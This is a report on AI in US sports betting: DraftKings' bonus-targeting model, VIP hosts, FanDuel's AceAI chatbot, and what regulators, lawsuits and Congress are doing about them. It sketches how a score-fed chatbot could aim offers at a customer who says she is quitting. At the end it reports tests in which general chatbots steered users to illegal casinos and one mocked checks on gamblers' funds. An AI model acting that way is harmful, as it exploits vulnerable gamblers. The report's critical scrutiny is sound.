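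At least one competitor, Fanatics, made a different choice. It uses a system called Neccton, developed by the gambling researcher Michael Auer, which scores players on dozens of behavioural indicators so that staff can decide whose account to review first. Anthony D'Angelo, who heads responsible gaming at Fanatics, described the system in the Washington Examiner's *AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling* and said that the company does not touch the algorithm. Fanatics' use of the system shows that a large American operator finds predictive scores usable, but it doesn't prove that the system reduces harm.

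### DraftKings' denial and its answer to Congress

Kalani's main defence was that the tools in the Times report are no different from those that other companies use to attract customers. She added that people who bet within their means are paying for entertainment. The comparison with other companies is probably accurate about the method, since retailers also try to send discounts only to people whose spending will change. It is weaker on consequences, because a shopper who responds strongly to a discount gets goods for the money, and few shoppers spend $2,100 because of a $20 voucher.

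In October 2026, three Democrats in Congress asked DraftKings and other companies about their VIP programmes. DraftKings replied in November, denying that it targeted customers who were likely to lose, but it withheld figures on losses and revenue (Tupikova, 2026, *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*). The company also said that its VIP programme does not target problem gamblers, and it described its safeguards, checks on hosts and limits on its use of AI (Mitic, 2026, *DraftKings Rejects VIP Targeting Claims in Congress Reply*).

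Whether the denial contradicts the Times depends partly on what "targeting" means. Customer A loses only $40 in a normal week, so a company that sends A a bonus isn't picking its heaviest losers. It could truthfully deny ranking people by their past losses and still choose A because it expects A to lose more. A policy from late 2026 may also differ from a model built in 2023.

The missing figures would help settle this. The most useful ones would compare the losses of customers who got bonuses with those of similar customers who didn't, broken down by elasticity score and markers of harm. A company facing lawsuits has ordinary legal reasons to keep such figures private, so its refusal to release them isn't evidence that they are bad. But without them, lawmakers can't check the company's denial.

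### What regulators and plaintiffs are doing

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission responded within a week. On 24 September its chair, Jordan Maynard, told the executive director, Dean Serpa, to ask DraftKings about the details of the Times report and to look at how every licensed sportsbook in the state uses AI. Another commissioner, Paul Brodeur, called the report disturbing but noted that shoppers meet similar technology in every other kind of retail. The commission had already paid for a university study of AI in gambling and set up a working group.

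A review of sportsbooks may miss part of the problem, because the 2023 model scored casino players. The commission would need to find out whether DraftKings applies a similar score to sports bettors. A survey that asks companies for general descriptions of their AI use could easily miss this. The commission would learn more from the list of inputs, the rule that turns a score into an offer, and the results of tests like the one Butts ran.

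Pearson (2026) reported in *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* that on 15 October Louisiana's gaming board postponed the renewal of the company's five-year licence and granted a four-month permit while investigators look into the matter. The board was responding to the Times's reporting and a ProPublica test in which a reporter bet like a problem gambler and became a VIP. Maine's regulator has said it is monitoring AI "locally and nationally". The state has no rule on AI in gambling, and its draft code for online casinos would not add one, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling*.

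Within two weeks of the Times report, a bettor filed a proposed class action in federal court in Boston. Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* reports the claim that DraftKings uses AI to identify vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose and then entices them with promotions. A judge has to certify the class before the bettor can sue on behalf of the others. The plaintiff would probably also have to show more than the model's existence, because a customer who lost money after a bonus might have lost it anyway. The evidence on that point is in DraftKings' own test data.

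The city of Baltimore had made similar accusations long before the Times published. In April 2025 it sued DraftKings and FanDuel, alleging that they used predictive models with personalised promotions, phone notifications and VIP programmes to exploit vulnerable bettors, including people with signs of gambling disorder. According to the AI Incident Database's *FanDuel* entry, the city also claims that the companies designed these systems to maximise each customer's lifetime value, the total revenue they expect from that person. The testimony in the Times makes the existence of such models more credible, at least at DraftKings, but it does not establish that they harmed people in Baltimore, where the casino model may never have run.

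### Would a ban on AI reach the model, or a chatbot?

The best-known proposal for a federal rule is the SAFE Bet Act, which Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Paul Tonko introduced in 2024 and again in March 2025. It would ban sports betting in any state whose programme lacks federal approval. One of the minimum standards for approval would forbid operators to use AI to track an individual's sports bets, to create an offer or promotion aimed at a specific individual, or to create gambling products such as microbets, which are quick bets on single moments of a game. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

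The American Gaming Association, the industry's main trade group, attacked the 2024 version as heavy-handed federal interference in a field that states already regulate. The clause banning the use of AI to track bets would also stop companies from using software like Neccton to look for signs of harm, unless the law made an exception for protecting customers.

The second purpose, individual offers, comes closest to what the Times described. But the bill is about sports betting, and DraftKings' model scored casino customers, so the company could perhaps comply and keep using it. The clause's reach also depends on what counts as AI. A marketing team could get some of the same effect with a handwritten rule, such as sending another bonus to everyone who deposited at least $50 after the last one. A ban based on the purpose rather than the technology would cover both AI and handwritten rules.

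A chatbot would fall under the clause if it offered one customer a bonus or a better price, because that is an offer to a specific individual. It is less clear whether the clause would apply if a customer asked about tonight's game and the chatbot praised a parlay (a combined bet that pays only if every part wins) that anyone can buy at the same price. The company has made no special offer, and a court might see the recommendation as a promotion or as an answer to a question. The ban on tracking might matter more here, because a chatbot that remembers a customer's earlier bets is arguably tracking that customer.

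Massachusetts has taken another approach. Its data-privacy regulation for sports betting, 205 CMR 257, restricts the use of customers' personal data to promote bets or offers through algorithms or AI systems that are known, or can reasonably be expected, to make the platform more addictive. Brodeur described the state as one of the few, and perhaps the only one, whose gambling rules mention AI. The restriction depends on a system's effect, whatever its format, so it could apply to a chatbot as easily as to a scoring model. However, a regulator has to show what the company knew or should have expected. This gives companies an unfortunate incentive not to check whether their elasticity scores overlap with signs of harm, because a company that never checks would be harder to catch than one that checks and carries on.

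Ohio's regulators have proposed a narrower rule, which would limit when betting apps can send advertisements to customers who have opted into responsible gaming tools, such as deposit limits. An inspector could check compliance from a list of messages and dates, without understanding any model. But the rule would protect only people who have already signed up for a tool, and its effect on chatbots would depend on whether mentioning a bonus in a chat the customer opened counts as sending an advertisement.

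### If the score fed a chatbot

Connecting the two systems would be simple. Before a conversation starts, the company's software would look up the customer's score and add a line to the chatbot's hidden instructions, telling it whether it may offer a bonus and, if so, how large. The chatbot would then choose when to make the offer and how to word it. Nothing in the Times investigation suggests that DraftKings has done this.

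The conversation could also change the score. Suppose customer A types that she plans to stop gambling, and her expected loss without a bonus falls from $40 to zero. If her expected loss with a bonus stays at $130, the company's net gain from sending it rises from $70 to $110. Even if her plan made her somewhat harder to tempt, and her expected loss with the bonus fell to $100, the net gain would still rise to $80. A system that simply maximised this number would be more likely to offer her a bonus after she said she planned to quit.

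A company could prevent this with a rule that overrides the score and blocks offers to anyone who mentions stopping, money trouble or distress, or whose account shows enough markers of harm. An LLM could recognise many such statements. The rule would need to be separate from the sales calculation, because a system that weighed possible harm against expected revenue might still make offers to some of these customers.

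Over time, the company could also test the chatbot's wording the way Butts tested bonuses, by trying different approaches on similar customers and keeping the approaches that produced the largest losses. The chatbot could end up with a manipulative script that no person wrote. An inspector who read the transcripts would see a friendly message and a $20 bonus, but would also need the scores and the test results to find out why that customer got it.

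## VIP hosts: personal persuasion by human staff

DraftKings used a model to choose who should get a bonus. Betting companies also employ people, called VIP hosts, to deliver bonuses personally to their biggest customers. VIP hosts are the best-documented example of one-to-one persuasion in gambling, because lawsuits and reporters have made some of their messages public. An AI agent might one day do some or all of a host's job.

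### How a host works

Customers usually qualify for a host by how much they bet. FanDuel awards five loyalty points for each dollar spent on contest entry fees, and VIP status requires 600,000 points, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FanDuel sent a personal message from Phillies star Bryce Harper* (2026). At that rate, a customer would have to spend $120,000 on entry fees. The points expire after a year of inactivity.

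Companies also approach promising newcomers. Joe Early, a restaurant manager, had only recently joined DraftKings when a representative contacted him three times to invite him to try its VIP programme (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026, *He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings*).

The host then keeps in touch by text and email, often about things other than betting. Terry Thompson, a FanDuel customer from Pennsylvania, got frequent texts from his host about the Philadelphia Eagles, restaurants, travel and family, though the conversations often came back to his bets. Danny Funt, who wrote a 2026 book on American sports betting, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that companies want these customers to see the host as a friend. A customer who cuts back then risks losing a friend as well as the perks, a risk that doesn't arise when ignoring a promotional email.

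Hosts also hand out betting credits and gifts. Thompson got champagne and tickets to games, and FanDuel flew him and his son to a Super Bowl. DraftKings let Early shoot hoops on the Boston Celtics' court and have dinner with former players. Sayre reported that operators can see when a customer last used the app, and that they offer credits to bring back the most valuable customers who have stopped using it. A host can combine such an offer with a friendly question about how the customer is doing.

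### A reporter who bet like a problem gambler

Jake Pearson, a reporter at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, tested how DraftKings would treat a customer with obvious signs of a gambling problem. Pearson and Alcantara published the results in *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* on 26 September 2026. Pearson began as a cautious $40 bettor, then imitated a compulsive one by raising his stakes after losses, playing 500 rounds of blackjack in one weekend and placing 64 bets on tennis in two hours. About a week in, he lost $1,800 on basketball in one night while chasing his losses. The next day, DraftKings invited him by email to try out for its VIP programme, and it later made him a VIP.

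Pearson said in an interview for Marketplace's *Are sports betting apps doing enough to help problem gamblers?* (2026) that he had bet for more than 70 days with a budget of $22,000 and lost a net $10,700. He counted 14 warnings inside the app. DraftKings counted 32 responsible gaming notices, but its figure includes emails, so the two counts don't necessarily conflict.

DraftKings first showed Pearson a warning after he had lost thousands of dollars, and it did so because the law required it, not because of how he was betting. He clicked "I Understand" and carried on. Some later warnings seemed to respond to his behaviour, but within a day, or even hours, DraftKings might send him a promotion for the same kind of bet. Pearson wrote in October that the app kept encouraging him to bet even after he had opted into tools meant to slow him down. Lori Kalani of DraftKings told him that the notices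 were appropriate for his behaviour. She also said DraftKings cuts customers off "all the time", but the company doesn't disclose how often.

The test used one account, with no second account that staked the same amounts without chasing losses. It therefore can't show whether DraftKings invited Pearson because he chased his losses or because he spent a lot. The second explanation is less sinister, but it would still mean that a night of loss chasing did not delay the invitation. The test also provides more evidence about how the company selects VIPs than about how hosts talk to them.

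Early, a real customer with a gambling addiction, had a similar experience. Over two years he staked more than a million dollars, lost more than $100,000 and rose to DraftKings' second-highest VIP level. He also crossed thresholds that DraftKings says it uses to spot potential problem gamblers. The company kept rewarding him for betting while sending him, by its own count, nearly 300 responsible gaming messages, or about three a week. Early's memory may be unreliable, but he doesn't recall any of them interrupting his betting, which he puts down partly to the promotions that arrived at the same time.

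### What Thompson and Fischer allege

Thompson started betting with FanDuel in 2020 and got a VIP host the next year. His lawsuit alleges that the host urged him to bet more even when he showed signs of financial strain. In late December 2022, after further losses, the host texted, "Are we gonna take a little break and start fresh in the New Year?" Thompson answered, "I'll try." On 13 January the host offered him two Super Bowl tickets, with free transport and invitations to parties. The host knew Thompson was supposed to be taking a break, and the gift gave Thompson a reason to stay close to the company, though it may have been a routine reward that many VIPs got that month.

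In November 2024, when Thompson was deep in debt, the host sent him a 21-second video of the baseball star Bryce Harper. Harper greeted him by name, mentioned his son and said the host wanted him to have an "extra special Thanksgiving". Harper has since said he recorded the message through Cameo, which sells personalised celebrity videos, and did not know about Thompson's addiction or FanDuel's plans for the clip. The video doesn't ask Thompson to bet, and someone checking it for misleading claims or pressure to gamble would find neither, because its effect depends on who sent it, to whom and when.

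Thompson says he took out second and third mortgages and sold his shares in the investment company he had run. He later entered a psychiatric facility. In March 2026 the non-profit Public Health Advocacy Institute sued FanDuel, DraftKings, the National Football League and the data company Genius Sports in a Philadelphia court on behalf of Thompson and another bettor, Christopher Sage. Thompson's host is also a defendant. By early September, FanDuel, DraftKings, the league and Genius Sports had each asked for the case to be dismissed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers accuse FanDuel of 'promoting addiction' amid battle over VIP promotions*.

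Sage's complaint also alleges that a DraftKings host kept contacting him and tried to lure him back after he had joined Pennsylvania's self-exclusion list (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This would be easier to check than whether a friendship was sincere, because a court could compare the dates of the messages with the date he joined the list.

The sums in these cases show why hosts focus on keeping people betting. Front Office Sports (2026) reports that Thompson lost $1.52 million at FanDuel and $336,000 at DraftKings. The table compares losses with stakes where both figures are public. The percentages are approximate because several amounts are minimums.

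| Customer and company | Total staked | Lost | Share of stakes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson, FanDuel | $18.5 million | $1.52 million | 8% |
| Sage, FanDuel | $1.6 million | $133,000 | 8% |
| Sage, DraftKings | $360,000 | $42,000 | 12% |
| Early, DraftKings | $1 million | $100,000 | 10% |

These rates are close to the 8.7% of betting stakes that British operators kept in Forrest and McHale's data. The four rows therefore suggest that VIPs lose mainly because they stake so much, rather than because they make unusually bad bets. A host can raise the company's revenue without recommending a bet. At Thompson's rate, FanDuel would recover the cost of a $5,000 trip once he had staked an extra $61,000, about a week's betting at his average pace.

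Kavita Fischer, the psychiatrist who struggled to get onto Pennsylvania's self-exclusion list, has also sued DraftKings. She alleges that the company recklessly induced her to gamble despite repeated signs of addiction. According to Front Office Sports, she says in her complaint that DraftKings made her a VIP on 8 December 2022. Between 1 January and 2 April 2023 she made 446 deposits, almost five a day, totalling more than $208,000, and lost over $153,000.

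In The Wall Street Journal's *They Were VIP Gamblers With Betting Problems. Now, They're Suing DraftKings*, Fischer said that her host kept giving her credits after she had said she should quit. The Journal put the credits at about $36,000 over the first four months of 2023. When she said she was having trouble paying her mortgage and asked whether the company made loans, the host's reply included resources for problem gamblers. The host therefore recognised a possible problem, but if Fischer's account is right, DraftKings had no effective rule for stopping the credits once a host did so. A company spokesman said that loyalty programmes are common in many industries and that DraftKings gives players tools and support for responsible play.

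These remain allegations, and the plaintiffs have an interest in making their hosts' behaviour look as bad as possible. Even if every message is genuine, a court would have to decide how much of the loss the messages caused. Thompson and Fischer were heavy gamblers before they had hosts, because companies assign hosts to customers who bet heavily. No experiment has assigned hosts at random, so it is unclear how much similar customers would have lost without one.

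### FanDuel's answer to Congress

The Harper video led to a congressional inquiry. On 10 August 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representatives Paul Tonko and Valerie Foushee told FanDuel in a letter to end its VIP programme and asked it eight questions (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2026). They asked, for example, how many VIPs had tried to cut back or close their accounts but got perks instead, and how many of those kept betting.

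FanDuel replied four days later in its *Response to Senator Blumenthal and Representatives Foushee and Tonko's Request for Information* (2026). The company said its hosts, whom it calls account managers, earn a salary that doesn't depend on how much their customers bet or lose. It said they get mandatory training in the signs of problem gambling, followed by quarterly sessions. It also said VIPs get more oversight than other customers, because it reviews their history before inviting them and hosts regularly discuss spending limits, breaks and self-exclusion with them.

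A host on commission would earn more from a customer who was losing control. A salary removes that incentive but doesn't make the job neutral. According to the letter, one aim of the programme is to keep these customers choosing FanDuel over its competitors. Managers could still promote or dismiss hosts based on how many customers stay, though the letter doesn't describe how FanDuel judges a host's performance.

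FanDuel also said that it immediately and permanently excludes anyone who tells it that they have a gambling problem. That rule doesn't cover somebody who only agrees to "try" to take a break. A customer who enjoys the host's company also has a reason not to admit to a problem, because doing so would end the relationship. FanDuel says its staff look for less explicit signs too, such as cancelled withdrawals and worrying statements in the app's chat, and can respond with anything from advice to a permanent ban.

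Legal Sports Report's *FanDuel Answers Some Of The Questions Posed By Congress* found that FanDuel's letter left five of the eight questions unanswered, including those about customers who had tried to cut back and about offers to people on a losing streak. According to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, the lawmakers called the reply "misleading and incomplete" in early September and repeated all eight questions, with a deadline of 17 September. The reply was incomplete, but judging whether it was misleading would require evidence of how FanDuel applies its policies, and the letter only describes them.

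Tupikova's *Lawmakers Demand FanDuel Hand Over the 30 Celebrity Videos* (2026) reported on 7 October that the three lawmakers wanted copies of all 30 personalised videos of athletes and entertainers that FanDuel had sent to VIPs. The Harper message was therefore unusual but not unique. Later that month the lawmakers widened the inquiry to DraftKings, BetMGM, Caesars, Fanatics and two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket (Tupikova, 2026, *Blumenthal Widens VIP Probe to Sportsbooks, Kalshi and Polymarket*). They also asked about the companies' use of AI (SBC Americas, 2026, *Blumenthal Gambling Probe Expands Beyond Sportsbooks*). DraftKings issued its November denial in reply to these questions.

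### Could software do the job?

Software already does some of a host's analytical work, such as calculating what a player is worth. Thompson and Sage allege that FanDuel and DraftKings use AI to study each customer's betting history and market personalised bets. Their allegation is about using AI to target customers, not to converse with them. In its August letter, FanDuel mentions AI and machine learning only as ways to protect customers, which doesn't rule out other uses.

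Next, an LLM could draft a text about last night's game, and a human host could approve it and send it under their own name. One host could then look after many more people, and customers could find the change to LLM-drafted texts hard to notice. In a fully automated service, the LLM would hold the whole conversation and issue credits within limits set by the company.

Cost may matter most, because it determines who gets a host. Suppose a human host costs $100,000 a year and looks after 200 customers, or $500 each. If customers lose 8% of what they stake, each must stake an extra $6,250 a year to cover that. If an automated host costs $10 per customer, the extra stake falls to $125. Even a "Chad", the type of customer who averaged under $20 a bet at PointsBet, would cover that with about seven extra bets. These costs are invented, but any large fall in cost would make it profitable to give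 personal attention to people who bet far less. Many of them would have lower incomes, so smaller losses could do them serious harm.

| | Human host | Automated host |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Worth paying only for heavy bettors | Could be low enough for ordinary customers |
| Scale | A limited list, with gaps for sleep and holidays | Any number of customers at any hour |
| Records | Texts, emails and possibly unrecorded calls | Potentially every message, instruction and offer |
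| Noticing distress | Can draw on a long acquaintance, but may miss or ignore signs | Can check every message, but may misread it |

It isn't clear that automated hosts would be as persuasive as human ones. Much of a human host's influence seems to come from friendship, and customers may care less about disappointing a machine. The experiments with loan calls partly support this, but those bots made short, scripted calls, whereas an LLM could chat with a customer about their team for years. A company could also avoid the disadvantage by letting customers believe a human wrote the messages.

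Automation could help regulators most by creating searchable records. Thompson's texts became public because he sued. If software sent every message and offer, a company could search its logs for customers who had said they wanted to cut back, and count how many got a bonus within the next week. It could not credibly tell Congress that the question was too difficult to answer. But this would help regulators only if the company kept the logs and they could demand them.

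Human hosts can object to what they see and talk about it afterwards, an advantage that logs can't replace. Much of what is known about DraftKings' model comes from former employees. With an automated host, fewer people could give such accounts, although those who built and supervised it could still speak out.

In the Thompson and Fischer cases, both hosts apparently saw that something was wrong, but the gifts or credits continued, which suggests that noticing distress is not enough to stop such offers. An LLM could make the same mistake thousands of times if its instructions rewarded deposits, though it might also follow a rule against such offers that a human under pressure would bend. Self-exclusion is the simplest case, because software that checks the state's list before every message would not contact anyone on it, provided that the list was up to date and the company had matched the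 names correctly.

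## FanDuel's AceAI: a chatbot that builds bets

An automated VIP host is still hypothetical, but FanDuel already has a chatbot, AceAI, that answers customers' questions about sport and turns their typed requests into bets. FanDuel launched it in early 2025 for about 1% of its customers. At first it covered only the NFL and the NBA, the main American football and basketball leagues, according to the Daily Racing Form, citing Forbes.

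*Flutter Entertainment plc stock* (2026), an article for investors that cites the company's blog, reports that around half of FanDuel's US customers could use AceAI by late May 2026, and that the company planned to offer it to the rest soon. Customers had sent it more than 158,000 queries since launch. FanDuel also added soccer to AceAI before the World Cup opened on 11 June. In September, it launched AI research tools across its sportsbook app for the new NFL season, according to *FanDuel Adds Rewards Club, AI Tools Ahead of NFL Season* (2026). AceAI may therefore now be available to all US customers.

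Customers have made little use of AceAI so far. It had received 158,000 queries nationwide in over a year, fewer than the 202,033 unique users FanDuel counted in Massachusetts in March 2026. HelloRookie's *FanDuel's AceAI Betting Assistant Hits 158,000 Queries* interprets the total as a sign that customers' interest has outlasted their initial curiosity. But HelloRookie promotes sign-up offers for FanDuel, and a few enthusiasts could have sent most of the queries.

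### From a sentence to a betting slip

A customer can ask AceAI how many points LeBron James scored in his last three games, and it looks up the answer. The customer can also ask for a bet, such as a parlay in which the quarterback Lamar Jackson scores a touchdown and the basketball player Jayson Tatum makes at least six assists, and AceAI assembles it in the chat.

FanDuel hasn't published the software's design, but any tool that handles such a request has to recognise the two players, match "scores a touchdown" to a bet that FanDuel sells, find the current odds and put both bets on a betting slip. The slip is the app's order form, which shows the bets, the odds and the stake. The customer risks no money until they submit it.

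Without AceAI, the customer would have to find the Jackson bet in one menu and the Tatum bet in another. With it, the customer can ask for both in one sentence. This is convenient for someone who has already decided what to bet on, but it also removes a delay in which some people would have changed their minds.

### Does AceAI recommend bets?

FanDuel told the Massachusetts Gaming Commission in its *T1 2026 Sports Wagering Report* (2026) that AceAI helps customers research statistics and generates betting slips from their requests. It described the tool as "specifically designed not to provide any bet guidance, recommendations, advice" or anything else that would tell a customer to make a specific bet.

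Others have described AceAI differently. In *Artificial Intelligence, Real Consequences*, Edelstein (2025) paraphrased the gambling analyst Brad Allen as saying that the chatbot offers customers statistics and "suggested parlays". HelloRookie wrote that it helps people analyse "betting angles". Jon Sadow, who led AceAI's development, told Forbes that FanDuel's data could "empower" customers to make educated decisions.

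Sadow's description fits what FanDuel told the regulator, because a company can supply data without saying what to do with it. A suggested parlay doesn't fit FanDuel's statement. Allen may have been speaking loosely, or FanDuel may have changed the product in the year between his comment and its report to Massachusetts.

A simple test is to type "build me a good parlay for tonight". If FanDuel's statement is accurate, AceAI should decline or ask which bets the customer wants. If it picks the bets itself, it has made a recommendation, even if it labels the result something else. A regulator could run a few hundred requests like this in an afternoon. No published test of this kind seems to exist.

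### Steering without advice

Even if AceAI passes that test, it could influence what people bet by how it fills in details they leave out. Suppose a customer types, "I think Jackson and Tatum will both have big games." AceAI has to turn "big games" into specific numbers, such as one touchdown or two for Jackson and six assists or eight for Tatum. It also has to create either two separate bets or one parlay. Many customers will probably accept whatever appears on the slip, so the default matters even though they can change it.

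A similar problem arises when FanDuel doesn't offer the exact bet a customer requests. If the customer asks for a bet on Tatum making six assists, and FanDuel offers five or seven but not six, a helpful assistant would propose one of those. The customer didn't ask for either, so this is at least a mild suggestion.

The choice of statistics can also influence people. Suppose a player has averaged 24 points this season but 31 over his last three games, and FanDuel offers a bet on him scoring 28 or more. Both averages are accurate, but the recent one makes the bet look much better. If a customer asks "how has he been playing?" instead of asking about the last three games, AceAI chooses which statistic to give.

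Neither average shows whether the bet is worth taking at the odds offered. FanDuel has the same figures and can take them into account when it sets the odds. If a winning bet returns 1.909 times the stake, the bettor needs a 52.4% chance of winning to break even, because 1 ÷ 1.909 = 0.524. An assistant that supplies statistics but doesn't compare the chance of winning with the break-even chance may make customers more confident without improving their bets.

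How easy AceAI makes betting could matter more than any of these details. HelloRookie argues that it will help casual fans bet on World Cup teams they know little about, in matches they would otherwise not bet on. This is good for FanDuel's revenue, but it means customers bet on more matches at odds that favour the company.

The chat format may not steer people by itself, since the neutral chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment did not do significantly better than a search page. But AceAI could still increase how often people bet without changing which bets they choose.

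FanDuel may already have the data to show whether AceAI changes how people bet. Half of its customers had AceAI in May 2026. If FanDuel chose them at random, it could compare their stakes, deposits and parlays with those of the other half. HelloRookie notes that FanDuel hasn't disclosed how many queries lead to a bet. That number would be less useful than the comparison, because many people who ask AceAI for a bet would have placed it anyway.

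### What a parlay costs

AceAI's effect on parlays matters most, because parlays cost customers more than single bets do. At standard American odds, a winning $10 bet on an even-chance event returns $19.09, including the original $10. The bettor wins half the time, so the average return is $9.55, a loss of about 4.5% of the stake.

A parlay multiplies the payouts of its parts, but it also multiplies their chances of winning. If the parts are independent even-chance bets, the formula for a parlay of *n* bets is:

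average loss = 1 − (0.5 × 1.909)ⁿ

| Bets combined | Chance that all win | Return on a winning $10 stake | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $19 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 25% | $36 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 12.5% | $70 | 13.0% |
| 4 | 6.25% | $133 | 17.0% |
| 6 | 1.6% | $484 | 24.4% |

The loss grows because a parlay works like a series of bets in which the customer stakes the whole return from each win on the next event, and the company takes its 4.5% every time. On average, a customer loses 45 cents by splitting $10 evenly among four single bets, and $1.70 by putting the $10 on a parlay of the same four. A default that combines bets could therefore nearly quadruple what the company expects to earn from the same stake.

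But parlays don't always make people lose more. Someone who instead bet $10 on each of the four events separately would stake $40 and lose $1.82 on average, slightly more than with the $10 parlay. Some people are also willing to pay for a small chance of a large prize, as with a lottery ticket.

Near misses are another concern because gambling researchers have long suspected that they encourage people to keep playing. A parlay of four even-chance bets loses by exactly one bet 25% of the time, four times as often as it wins. In the season before September 2025, DraftKings counted more than 30 million parlays of three or more bets that lost because of a single one, according to *How Major Sportsbooks Are Welcoming Back Bettors For NFL Season* (James, 2025). The company introduced a feature that lets some customers drop a losing bet from a parlay and be paid on the rest.

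Real parlays can cost more than the table shows. If each part costs the bettor 8% instead of 4.5%, a four-part parlay costs 28%. Parlays within one match are also harder to judge, because the parts affect each other. When a quarterback throws for many yards, his receivers are more likely to score, so the company can't simply multiply the odds. It prices the combination with its own model, which customers can't easily check.

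New Jersey and Illinois report parlays separately from other bets. In both states, operators have tended to keep well over 10% of parlay stakes, compared with roughly 5% of stakes on single bets.

FanDuel's Massachusetts figures combine all bets. Between October 2025 and April 2026, customers there staked $1.36 billion, and FanDuel reported a margin of 11.79%, with monthly margins between 7.54% and 13.46%. That margin would be hard to reach with even-chance single bets alone. If single bets cost customers 4.5% of their stakes and parlays cost them 17%, parlays would have to make up about 58% of stakes to produce it. This is only an illustration, since real costs vary and match results can move the margin, but it suggests that parlays are already a large part of the business.

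AceAI fits that business well. FanDuel's launch examples included a parlay, and *Sports Betting Goes Agentic*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the tool mainly as a way to build parlays.

### Can it spot a gambling problem?

The Daily Racing Form also reported that AceAI can help detect warning signs of problem gambling. If it detects any, it directs the customer to resources such as FanDuel's responsible gambling site and alerts the employees who monitor problem gambling.

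This could be valuable because few customers take a break from betting on their own. In Massachusetts, customers took a timeout on 0.5% of registered FanDuel accounts between October 2025 and April 2026.

But there appears to be no published test of whether the detection works, and FanDuel provides little information about it in later documents. The company's report to Massachusetts lists only research and betting slips as AceAI's functions. FanDuel's August 2026 letter to Congress doesn't mention AceAI, even where it covers staff monitoring of the app's chat. The letter gives more detail about Real-Time Check-In, a separate machine learning system that flags deposits out of line with a customer's usual pattern. FanDuel then asks the customer to reconsider, and for the most unusual deposits requires them to lower the amount or set a limit. Because that system works from deposits, it isn't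 evidence that AceAI correctly interprets what people type.

Independent testers could send AceAI ordinary requests, explicit statements such as "I can't stop betting", and vaguer ones such as "I need this one to win", then count how many worrying messages it caught and how many harmless ones it flagged. They should also check whether it still filled in the bet slip, because a chatbot that links to a helpline and then offers the requested parlay has detected the problem but done little to help. FanDuel would need to supply other evidence, such as how quickly staff respond to an alert and what they do.

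### What rivals offer

FanDuel's main competitors seem to have relied more on ready-made bets than on conversation. In April 2025, Allen said that DraftKings used AI for customer service and software development. In September 2025, DraftKings' chief product officer, Corey Gottlieb, told James that customers wanted bets based on the "five biggest headlines" about a game, not a giant library of options. For example, a bet on a quarterback's passing yards could be based on a story about whether he will bounce back. That month, Caesars was promoting Quick Picks, a feature for building parlays, and pre-built parlays during games.

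These products recommend bets more openly than AceAI is supposed to, and they do it without dialogue.

Independent companies sell assistants that do give tips. According to *Sports Betting Goes Agentic*, MonsterGPT costs $77 a month, predicts winners and adapts its analysis to a customer's past bets. Rithmm, which starts at $30 a month, lets customers build their own prediction models. Both earn money from subscriptions, so neither depends on its customers losing, but the fee makes it harder for customers to come out ahead. Someone who stakes $1,000 a month on even-chance bets would have to win 56.4% of them to cover both the bookmaker's margin and MonsterGPT's fee.

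Gambling researcher Kasra Ghaharian told the Washington Examiner that he expects many more LLM betting assistants. He wants regulators to explain the technology's risks and limits to its users.

### What US rules require

FanDuel runs online sportsbooks in 26 US jurisdictions, each with its own rules. State regulators typically license the company, decide which kinds of bets it can offer and require an independent laboratory to test its betting system. AceAI draws on FanDuel's existing catalogue, so a state has already allowed every bet that it can put on a slip. A regulator could therefore treat AceAI as a new way to choose approved bets and never examine its conversations. FanDuel says that AceAI gives no advice, which is a specific claim that regulators can test.

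Advertising rules generally forbid operators to mislead customers or target minors, and often require information about help for problem gambling. If AceAI's replies count as advertising, these rules would bar it from calling a parlay risk-free or inventing a player's record, but would probably allow a true but flattering statistic. Massachusetts' restriction on addictive uses of personal data could go further if FanDuel used customers' records to promote bets through AceAI. *Sports Betting And Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a proposed New York ban on notifications and texts from betting apps. The ban wouldn't cover AceAI, because the customer starts the chat.

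Several states also have laws on bots that deal with consumers. California's, in force since July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the conversation and encourage a purchase. A company can avoid liability by clearly disclosing the bot. The law has little bearing on AceAI for now, because California hasn't legalised online sports betting and the product's name already identifies it as AI.

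Maine, which allows online sports betting, has a 2025 law that requires a clear notice whenever a chatbot used in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. The state has no gambling rules specific to AI, but this general consumer law covers some of what such rules would. Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI to consumers who clearly ask, but its law is less relevant because the state bans gambling.

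A short notice that AceAI is software would satisfy all three laws, but customers wouldn't learn from it that FanDuel usually earns more when they combine their bets. The loan and book experiments suggest that these two kinds of disclosure can have quite different effects. Timothy Fong, a psychiatrist who co-directs the gambling studies programme at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested to Edelstein that companies label AI-created bets. Showing the bet's average cost on the slip would probably help more. For the four-part parlay in the table, the slip could read, "Average cost of this $10 bet: $1.70. As four separate $2.50 bets: 45 cents."

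## General-purpose chatbots that recommended illegal casinos

FanDuel's AceAI can offer only bets that FanDuel sells under a licence. But when someone asks ChatGPT, Gemini or another general-purpose chatbot where to gamble, it may name any site on the web, including casinos with no licence in that person's country. This is most dangerous for people who have excluded themselves from gambling, because schemes such as GamStop in Britain and Cruks in the Netherlands cover only licensed operators.

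### The March 2026 investigation

In March 2026, the Guardian and Investigate Europe, a cross-border group of journalists, published tests of chatbots' answers to questions about online casinos. In the British test, reporters gave six prompts about unlicensed casinos to Microsoft Copilot, Grok, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Gemini. According to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* (2026), all five recommended illegal operators. Only two mentioned support services for gambling addiction, and only Copilot and ChatGPT began any of their answers with a health warning. Some compared bonuses or highlighted fast payouts. Meta AI called checks on the source of a gambler's money "a bit of a buzzkill", although those checks can catch people gambling beyond their means.

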